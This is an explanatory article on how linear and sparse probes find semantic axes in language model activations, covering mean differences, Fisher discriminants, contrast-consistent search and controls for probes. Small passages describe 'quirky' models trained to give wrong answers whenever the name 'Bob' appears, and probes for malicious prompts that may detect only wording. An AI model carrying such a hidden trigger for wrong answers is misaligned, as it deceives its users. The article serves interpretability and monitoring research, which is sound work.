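# Semantic axes in language model activations: how linear and sparse probes find them, and whether they hold across layers and models

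## What is a semantic axis in a language model?

A semantic axis is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which inputs are ordered by a nameable property, such as bad to good, concrete to abstract, or false to true. The activations are lists of numbers that the model computes between receiving text and predicting the next word. Researchers look for these axes because they can use them to measure, with little computation, a property that the model's output may not show, and because pushing the activations along an axis can change what the model writes. Both uses depend on the axis being more than an accident of the examples, layer and model in which researchers found it.

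### From a sentence to a vector

A language model given the sentence "The soup was surprisingly good" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a mid-sized current model, that list has several thousand entries.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B). Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the vector at "good" can carry information about soup. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (the simplest sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to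 return it to the original size. Each entry in the longer list, measured after the nonlinear function, is called a neuron.

Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write the rule as r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ), where r(ℓ) is the vector at layer ℓ and Δ(ℓ) is what that layer adds. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is the activation where most researchers look for axes. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

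Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used this vector in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. It separated the two classes better than activations pooled over all the tokens, for both truthfulness and sentiment.

### Directions, projections and scores

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation at the last token is (3, 1) for "The soup was good", (1, 2) for "The soup was fine" and (−1, 2) for "The soup was awful". A direction is a vector whose length doesn't matter, so we can scale it to length 1, as in (0.8, 0.6). The projection of an activation onto that direction is their dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. "Good" gets 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0,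 "fine" gets 2.0 and "awful" gets 0.4, so (0.8, 0.6) is a bad-to-good axis, at least for these three sentences. An activation of (0, 5) would also score 3.0, whatever its sentence was about, because the projection ignores any difference at right angles to the direction.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. For vectors of length 1, it is their dot product. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0, a right angle. In a space with several thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. In 4,000 dimensions, their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 between two estimates of an axis is therefore far above chance, even though it looks low. A cosine near zero is little evidence about how two concepts relate.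 Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in a space that large.

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. It computes the projection, adds a constant, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. With the direction above and a constant of −1, the three soup sentences score 2.0, 1.0 and −0.6, so the probe labels the first two positive and the last negative. (How training picks the direction is the subject of the next section.)

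Researchers grade probes with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't depend on where the cut-off is set. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two positive sentences score 3.0 and 1.5 and two negative ones score 2.0 and 0.4, the positive sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Sadeghi and Becker's best directions for truthfulness and sentiment reached 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples in three models from different developers. These scores are high, but the AUROC measures only ordering, so a probe can rank every pair correctly and still have its cut-off in the wrong place.

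### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than transformers. Earlier systems gave each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in large bodies of text. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation between words corresponded to a roughly constant offset between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". How well this method solved analogies depended heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one benchmark but under 30% in a larger and more varied one.

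The offset between two opposites can also be used to measure other words. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, a preprint that led to a 2022 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, drew a line from words for "small" to words for "big" and projected the vectors of animal names onto it. With projection, dolphins and alligators can be close together on a size axis and far apart on a danger axis, as they are in people's judgments, whereas the overall distance between their vectors gives only one measure of similarity. To avoid relying on one pair of antonyms, the researchers took three words for each end and averaged the nine vector differences.

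Unlike word vectors, deep networks have layers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, at each layer of image classifiers to predict the picture's label, without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. No layer can add information about the picture that the pixels lacked, so the error must fall because the network puts existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use. But in a small digit-recognition network that had not yet been trained, passing the image through the random layers also cut the probe's error, from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score alone does not show that the property came from training.

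### The linear representation hypothesis

These findings contributed to the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) popularized a version in which a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space, and the activation is a sum of those directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present.

A plausible reason for models to store features along directions is that attention, the MLP and the unembedding all begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so the next component can easily read such features. Saurez and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem, but it covers only features that a linear map can already decode, so it assumes much of what we want to know. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer on modular division, with an MLP in place of the usual linear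 output. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other training runs, the network learned a linear representation and the probe worked too. A linear output seems to push networks towards linear representations, since a network without one can learn nonlinear ones.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three senses in which a concept can be "represented as a direction". In the *subspace* sense, the concept is a shared difference vector. For example, "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man". In the *measurement* sense, a linear probe can read the concept, such as whether the text will continue in French or in English. In the *intervention* sense, the concept can be changed by steering, which means adding a vector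 to the activations while the model runs. For example, the vector should turn English output into French without also changing male terms to female ones.

Park and colleagues tested all of these on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For each of 27 concepts, they collected word pairs and checked whether each pair's difference aligned more closely with the average difference of the other pairs than differences between random words did. This held for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction, which they had built from word pairs alone, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not, as expected. To test steering, they used the prompt "Long live the", which the model was most likely to continue with "king". As they added more of a male-to-female vector, "queen" became the top choice, and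 at the strongest setting "king" was no longer among the five most likely words.

They also proved that the three senses coincide if angles are measured so that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles to each other. This condition matters because a difference vector and a probe are different kinds of object, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) emphasizes. Suppose the difference vector and the probe are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If the first coordinate of every activation is multiplied by ten, which changes the units but not the concept, the difference vector becomes (10, 1). The probe has to become (0.1, 1) to keep giving the same scores, and the cosine between the two falls to 0.2.

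The proofs also cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding, whereas most published axes come from the middle of the model. In those middle layers, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detected truthfulness shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the average true and average false activations did, at the same side effect on unrelated text. A probe's accuracy at detecting a concept is therefore weak evidence that steering along its direction will work.

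Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which every feature is a linear direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false because some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any feature that isn't linear can be counted as an exception. They address this by stating each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. How the feature is defined can change the result. In a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", the probes reached 99%.

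### Superposition, and why directions

Looking at individual neurons would be simpler but may not work. One reason, given by Elhage and colleagues, is that the individual coordinates of the residual stream need have no special status. If we transform the vector with an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that read it, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the coordinates are entirely different. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) find in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that the coordinates of trained models are somewhat less arbitrary than this suggests. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with individual neurons.

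The other reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring points are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. This overlap is called interference, and it does little harm as long as neighbouring features are rarely active at the same time.

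An n-dimensional space has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many neurons are needed for linear probes to read the features. With m features in all and at most k of them active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough, and they proved that the number can't be much smaller. It grows only logarithmically with m, but roughly quadruples when k doubles.

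Garg and colleagues also show why the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions are not at right angles, so projecting onto (1, 0) to read "cat" would also pick up "happy". The probe (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the "happy" direction, so it gives exactly 0 for "happy" while still giving exactly 1 for "cat".

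If real models work this way, a concept will usually be spread over many neurons and each neuron will help represent many concepts, so a direction is the natural thing to search for. But Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far their findings from tiny networks generalise, and researchers still dispute how much neurons in large models mix concepts.

### Four kinds of stability

Researchers find a truth axis using particular examples, at one layer of one model. How useful the axis is depends on how well it still separates true statements from false ones when the examples, layer or model change.

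The examples used to compute an axis are the easiest thing to vary, and even small changes to them can move its direction. An axis computed from film reviews may or may not put restaurant reviews in order. Grand and colleagues used nine antonym lines for each property. The mean cosine between one line and the average of the other eight for the same property was 0.533, an angle of about 58 degrees. With the lines for other properties, it was 0.095. The choice of words therefore changed the axis substantially, but lines for the same property were still much more similar than lines for different properties.

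Whether a property can be read at every layer by a probe trained separately on each is easily confused with whether a direction found at one layer works at another. A property may be readable at every layer even though the direction from layer 14 is useless at layer 25. The residual stream has the same width throughout, so a direction from one layer can be applied mathematically at any other, but Yao and colleagues warn that equal width does not make the coordinates equivalent.

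Developers also fine-tune trained models on new data, or distil them by training another model to imitate their outputs. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and inherits its coordinates, so it makes sense to test the parent's axis on it directly, or to compute a new axis and measure the cosine between the two. These comparisons make sense for a distilled model only if it also started from the parent's weights.

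Separately trained models have no such starting point. Their activations can have different numbers of dimensions, in which case the cosine between an axis in one model and an axis in the other is undefined. Even when the dimensions match, the coordinates may not correspond. One can fit a map from one space to the other and use it to transfer the axis. One can also check whether both models put the same inputs in the same order along their axes, which is a weaker kind of agreement but needs no map.

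## How is an axis computed from examples?

Researchers compute an axis by running two contrasting sets of texts through a model, recording one activation per text at a chosen token and layer, and combining those activations into a single vector of length 1. The choice of texts, token and layer matters as much as the formula for combining the activations, because any consistent difference between the two sets ends up in the vector, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

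### Choosing the texts, the token and the layer

If we compute a bad-to-good axis from positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, the difference between the two sets of activations will mix sentiment with topic. The usual remedy is to write pairs of texts that differ only in the property we want, such as "The soup was good" and "The soup was awful". Subtracting one activation from the other then cancels what the two texts share.

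Even well-matched pairs can differ in more than the property. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses true and false statements about which country a city is in. Their truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them, so an axis computed from these statements alone might run from unlikely to likely text. When "not" is inserted, the correlation falls to −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Computing the axis from both kinds of statement cancels much of the effect of likelihood while preserving the difference in truth.

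The texts don't have to mention the concept. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each text into a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of a concept, such as happiness, in the text and ends just before the answer. The last token's activation should then contain what the model will use to answer. They also tried the activation at the word "happiness" in the prompt, which worked well in the middle layers, while the last token worked well in both the middle and later layers. For a behaviour such as honesty, which extends over a whole reply, they recorded the activation at every token of the reply.

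Marks and Tegmark chose their token by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and saved the activations. Then they ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto" and swapped in one saved activation at a time. If a swap makes the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that activation affects the answer. Apart from the city's name and the end of the prompt, the effect was concentrated at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. They chose the full stop, at layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes came from the word itself, and all the statements ending in "China" were close together whether they were true or false.

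To choose a layer, one can fit a direction at each layer and keep the one with the best AUROC on held-out examples. But when 32 layers are tried, one may score well by chance, so the examples used to pick the layer shouldn't also supply the reported result. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by choosing in advance a layer about 44% of the way through each model. When they later tested ten depths, the chosen layer's AUROC, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in all three models. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found that probes from middle layers generalised better than those from late ones, so they used the earliest layer that reached 95% of the best layer's margin above chance. For example, if the best layer scores 0.90, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88.

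### The mean difference

Write h for an activation, μ₁ for the average activation over the positive texts and μ₀ for the average over the negative ones. The mean difference and its unit vector are

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀,  w = Δμ / ‖Δμ‖,

where ‖Δμ‖ is the length of Δμ. If the texts come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives exactly the same vector, because the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. Pairing helps by balancing the texts, and the arithmetic is no different.

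The same goes for axes built from antonyms. With p words a at one end, q words b at the other, and v for a word's vector, the average over all the possible pairs is

(1/pq) Σᵢ Σⱼ [v(aᵢ) − v(bⱼ)] = average of v(a) − average of v(b).

The average of the nine small-to-big lines that Grand and colleagues used therefore equals the mean of three "big" word vectors minus the mean of three "small" ones. It is based on only six words, so it provides less evidence than nine independent measurements would. Some researchers scale each pair's difference to length 1 before averaging, so that one pair with a large difference can't dominate. The average then no longer equals the difference between the two means.

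Subtracting the same average activation from every text's activation beforehand changes neither Δμ nor the order of the texts along the axis. The length of Δμ determines how far steering shifts the activations.

### The Fisher discriminant

The mean difference depends only on the two class averages, but how well it separates individual texts also depends on how widely the activations spread around those averages. The within-class covariance S describes this spread. It is the covariance of the activations after subtracting from each one the mean of its class.

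Take a two-dimensional example with Δμ = (2, 2) and S = diag(9, 1). The classes are 2 apart on both coordinates, but within each class the variance is 9 on the first coordinate and only 1 on the second. The separation along a direction w is the gap between the average scores, measured in standard deviations of the score:

d′(w) = w·Δμ / √(wᵀSw).

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean difference points along (1, 1), so d′ = 4/√10 = 1.26 and the AUROC is 0.81. Using only the second coordinate gives a higher d′ of 2.00 and an AUROC of 0.92, because the mean difference gives the noisy first coordinate equal weight.

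The Fisher discriminant, which the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936, is the direction with the largest possible d′:

w ∝ S⁻¹Δμ.

When S is diagonal, this divides each coordinate's gap by its variance. Here the result is (2/9, 2), or (1, 9) after rescaling. Its d′ is 20/√90 = 2.11 and its AUROC is 0.93, slightly better than the second coordinate alone because the first still adds a little information. The Fisher direction lies 39 degrees from the mean difference, although both are computed from the same data. Multiplying (1, 9) by S gives (9, 9), which is the mean difference up to scale. The mean difference therefore describes how the classes differ, while the Fisher direction gives the coordinate weights for telling them apart.

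Standardising the data first can hide this choice, so two researchers who both report a "mean difference" may have computed different directions. If we divide each coordinate by its within-class standard deviation, here 3 and 1, the mean difference becomes (2/3, 2). Using that as a probe on the standardised activations gives the same scores as using the Fisher direction, (2/9, 2), on the original ones.

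### Between the two: the ridge family

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often have fewer examples than that. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, S has no inverse, because in at least 3,098 directions the texts show no within-class variation at all. The standard repair is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

w(λ) ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. Sadeghi and Becker used this family to move gradually from one direction to the other. When λ is very large, S hardly matters and w(λ) approaches the mean difference. When λ shrinks to zero, w(λ) approaches the Fisher discriminant, provided that S has an inverse.

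In the example, the average within-class variance is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Setting λ = 5 raises the variances from 9 and 1 to 14 and 6, which lowers their ratio from 9 to 2.3. The direction becomes (3, 7), which is 22 degrees from the mean difference and 17 degrees from the Fisher direction.

| λ | Direction | Angle from mean difference | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | (1, 9) | 39° | 2.11 | 0.93 |
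| 1 | (1, 5) | 34° | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| 5 | (3, 7) | 22° | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| 50 | (51, 59) | 4° | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 1) | 0° | 1.26 | 0.81 |

With these numbers, λ = 0 is best only because the example takes S as known. When S is estimated from too few texts, the limit at λ = 0 is, as Sadeghi and Becker note, the part of Δμ that lies outside every direction in which the training texts vary within their class, not the Fisher discriminant. All the positive training texts then get the same score, and all the negative ones get another. The classes look perfectly separated, but this may only reflect which texts happened to be in the sample.

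The effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations. The average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A λ of 1 would therefore give an axis close to the mean difference in LLaMA but barely change S in Gemma. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of the average variance. At a multiple of 1, as with λ = 5 above, S gets the same weight as a spread that has this average variance in every direction.

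### Logistic regression

Most linear probes come from logistic regression, which has no closed formula. It assigns each text a probability p = σ(w·h + b) of being positive, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training adjusts w and b to minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖².

Here yᵢ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and α sets a penalty on large weights. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is plenty of data, the fitted weight vector points along the Fisher direction. A very strong penalty moves it towards the mean difference, much as a large λ does.

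With few texts and many dimensions, some direction nearly always separates the training classes perfectly. As the penalty shrinks to zero, logistic regression then approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on the texts at the edge of that gap. Marks and Tegmark object that this can miss the direction along which a model stores a concept, even when the training texts contain no confound. Like the "cat" probe that had to avoid "happy", a logistic regression probe for truth tilts away from the stored direction if an unrelated feature isn't at right angles to it. Marks and Tegmark therefore recommend the mean difference, with the Fisher correction only when the new texts come from the same distribution as the training texts. The tilt is an advantage for someone who only wants to classify similar texts.

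### Paired differences without labels

All the formulas so far require someone to label the texts. Zou and colleagues avoid most of the labelling with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They run PCA on the differences between the activations of paired texts and use the first component as the axis, which they call a reading vector. Usually, 5 to 128 examples are enough. They need labels only afterwards, to decide which end of the axis is which and which layer to use. For one test of truthfulness, they used 25 labelled questions for both.

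PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which can remove the concept itself. Suppose four pairs, each taken as positive minus negative, give the differences (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which points along the concept. After it is subtracted, the main component is (0, 1), at a right angle to the concept. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference. The four then become (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1), their average is zero, and the main component is (1, 0), the direction of the concept.

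Even so, PCA finds the direction of greatest variation. If the second coordinates were ±3 instead of ±1, the main component would be (0, 1) again, whereas the mean of the original differences would still be (2, 0). Knowing which text in each pair is the positive one helps a lot when the concept isn't the largest difference between the two texts.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a model represents as true when nobody can supply labels. CCS turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". In place of labels, it relies on the logical constraint that exactly one of the two is true.

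The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, so CCS first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. It then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average over all the questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could minimize this term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5. The answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

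CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after correcting for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrong answers before the questions. This substantially reduced the accuracy of direct answers in only one model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80% on that model.

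But swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS cannot determine which end of its axis means "true", and Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings. A more serious problem is that swapping the two probabilities for any subset of the questions also leaves the loss unchanged. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe that tracks it reaches the best possible loss. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can do this or that training would find such a probe, so they tested this.

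They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad. Many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting point, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, they inserted a random opinion from a character called Alice, and CCS recovered her opinion instead of the review's. PCA and a simple clustering method failed in the same way. This suggests that CCS works when truth happens to be the most prominent difference left after the subtraction, and that the logical constraint contributes little. In the original experiments, PCA on the same pairs was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also concludes that subtracting the averages removes the yes/no difference,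 but that the next most salient feature need not be knowledge.

Mallen and colleagues found a related weakness in models that they had trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They tested probes on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt and measured how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful predictor each probe closed. CCS closed 54% of the gap when fitted only on easy questions from truthful contexts, but 15% when fitted on all the questions together, as its inventors intended. Logistic regression closed 75% when fitted on the same kind of pairs with labels for the easy truthful questions. They also compared the probes with random directions, because some random directions score well once labels have fixed their sign.

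CCS relies on negation, so an obvious test is how it responds to the word "not". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to harmful statements and their negations in 16 models, then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in models that had separated harmful from harmless statements well, as expected if the probe depends on meaning. Scores did not get worse in this way in models without a stable separation, so CCS scores from those models are hard to interpret.

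### The causal inner product

A change of coordinates can change the angle between two axes without changing the model's output, so the ordinary dot product is not necessarily the right measure of how related two concepts are. Park and colleagues worked out an alternative for the last layer, where the model scores each word by the dot product of the activation and the word's unembedding vector, γ.

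Their causal inner product is one that puts concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, at right angles. To find one without testing every pair, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French, for example, gives no information about whether it is male or female. This leads to

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that covariance is diag(9, 1) and two concepts have the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. Their causal inner product is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, a right angle. The large overlap on the first coordinate counts for less because all words vary a lot there.

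Park and colleagues, like Fisher, multiply a difference between vectors by an inverse covariance. Fisher's method applies this to a difference between activations to get a probe. Park and colleagues start from a difference between unembedding vectors, which already works as a probe on activations, and multiply it by Cov(γ)⁻¹ to get a steering vector. They used this method to obtain the male-to-female vector that changed "king" to "queen".

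In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. Most of the exceptions were related concepts, such as different verb forms or pairs of languages. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, perhaps because those languages have similar capitalisation rules. *When Language Representations Interact* reports that 28 contrasts between languages were also largely separable in three multilingual models.

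How much this proves is debatable. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality found in later work on hierarchical concepts, such as mammal and animal, is trivially true in such spaces. The pattern of exceptions is better evidence than the near-orthogonality itself. The formula also isn't unique, because the theory leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method also needs a concept with two values and pairs of single-token words that differ only in that concept. This rules out most properties of whole sentences.

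### Three methods, three directions

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares three standard formulas on cases where a developer's system prompt and a user give opposite instructions, for example to answer in JSON (a data format) and to answer in plain English. The researchers wrote 41 such conflicts, in many wordings. LLaMA-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of trials. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and used the mean difference, the Fisher discriminant (with a tiny λ of 10⁻⁶) and logistic regression to predict which side the model would obey.

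At their best layers, the three directions reached balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92, but they were almost unrelated to one another. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the mean difference and the Fisher direction, 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the Fisher direction and logistic regression. Random vectors in the model's 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of √(2/(4096π)), or about 0.012. The closest pair was therefore about 24 times as similar as chance, though still 73 degrees apart, and the mean difference and the Fisher direction were less than twice as similar as two random vectors. The three pairs ranked in the same order in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, with cosines between 0.03 and 0.37.

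The accuracies alone don't show that the model has three equally good axes. A classifier given only the conflict, the wording of the instructions and which side had asked for what, with no activations, reached an accuracy of 0.80. The mean difference beat this baseline by one percentage point in LLaMA and not at all in the other two models. Balancing the two outcomes overall doesn't balance them within each conflict, so the mean difference may largely reflect in which conflicts the model tends to follow the system prompt. The Fisher direction beat the baseline by 16 to 20 points in the three models, so it picked up something beyond the information given to that classifier.

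Two nearly perpendicular directions can both be informative, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the mean difference be Δμ = (100, 1) and the within-class covariance be S = diag(10000, 1). The Fisher direction is then (0.01, 1), which lies almost exactly along the second coordinate, while the mean difference lies almost exactly along the first. The cosine between them is 0.02, yet both separate the classes, with a d′ of 1.00 for the mean difference and 1.41 for the Fisher direction. For a cosine as low as 0.022, the largest within-class variance has to be at least 8,000 times the smallest.

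The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant would give the same direction only if activations spread equally in all directions. With enough data, logistic regression would then give that direction too. Otherwise, "the truth axis" or "the sentiment axis" means the direction that one formula gives for one set of texts, at one token and layer. The best formula depends on the use. For example, the Fisher direction best predicted which side LLaMA would follow, but adding it to the model's activations hardly changed the outcome.

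A low cosine between two published axes for the same concept may therefore come only from a difference in method. Comparing the same texts' scores along the two directions is more informative. In the last example, the scores correlate at 0.71 within each class, even though the directions are 89 degrees apart.

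## Does a probe read the concept, and does the model use it?

A probe can score well without detecting the concept it was trained to find. In the study of conflicting instructions above, the mean-difference probe barely outperformed a classifier with no access to the activations. Researchers therefore compare probes with controls, each of which tests one other explanation for a good score. Even if a probe passes every control, the information it found may not affect the model's output. Researchers have to change the activations to test whether it does.

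### Random labels

A flexible probe may learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with random labels. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

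A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% of the real labels right but also 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), so its small lead may only mean that individual words are easier to identify from it.

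The control needs adapting for an axis that orders whole sentences. If we shuffle the labels of 2,000 different reviews, no probe can reliably beat chance on new reviews, because the shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over. Scoring the probe on held-out reviews therefore already guards against plain memorisation, but shuffled labels still show how high the best of 32 layers would score by luck. A stricter control gives random labels to something that recurs in the training and test texts, such as the city a statement is about.

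A low selectivity is hard to interpret, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the remedy for probes that are too flexible. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table solves the control task for every word in the training data, so the task is easier than tagging real language, where one word can have several parts of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probed model has random weights, so a high control score can come from the activations as well as from the probe.

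### Classifiers that see only the text

A control with random labels can't reveal a cue that correlates with the real ones. If most of the harmful prompts in a dataset begin with "How to" and most of the harmless ones don't, a probe for harmfulness may detect only the phrasing. To check for this, one can train a simple classifier on the words and see whether it does as well as the probe.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared probes that detect malicious prompts in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences. As in earlier work, the harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, the probes scored above 98%, and the naive Bayes classifier scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets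 therefore can't show whether a probe detects harm or only wording, though the probes may not have used the same cues as the classifier.

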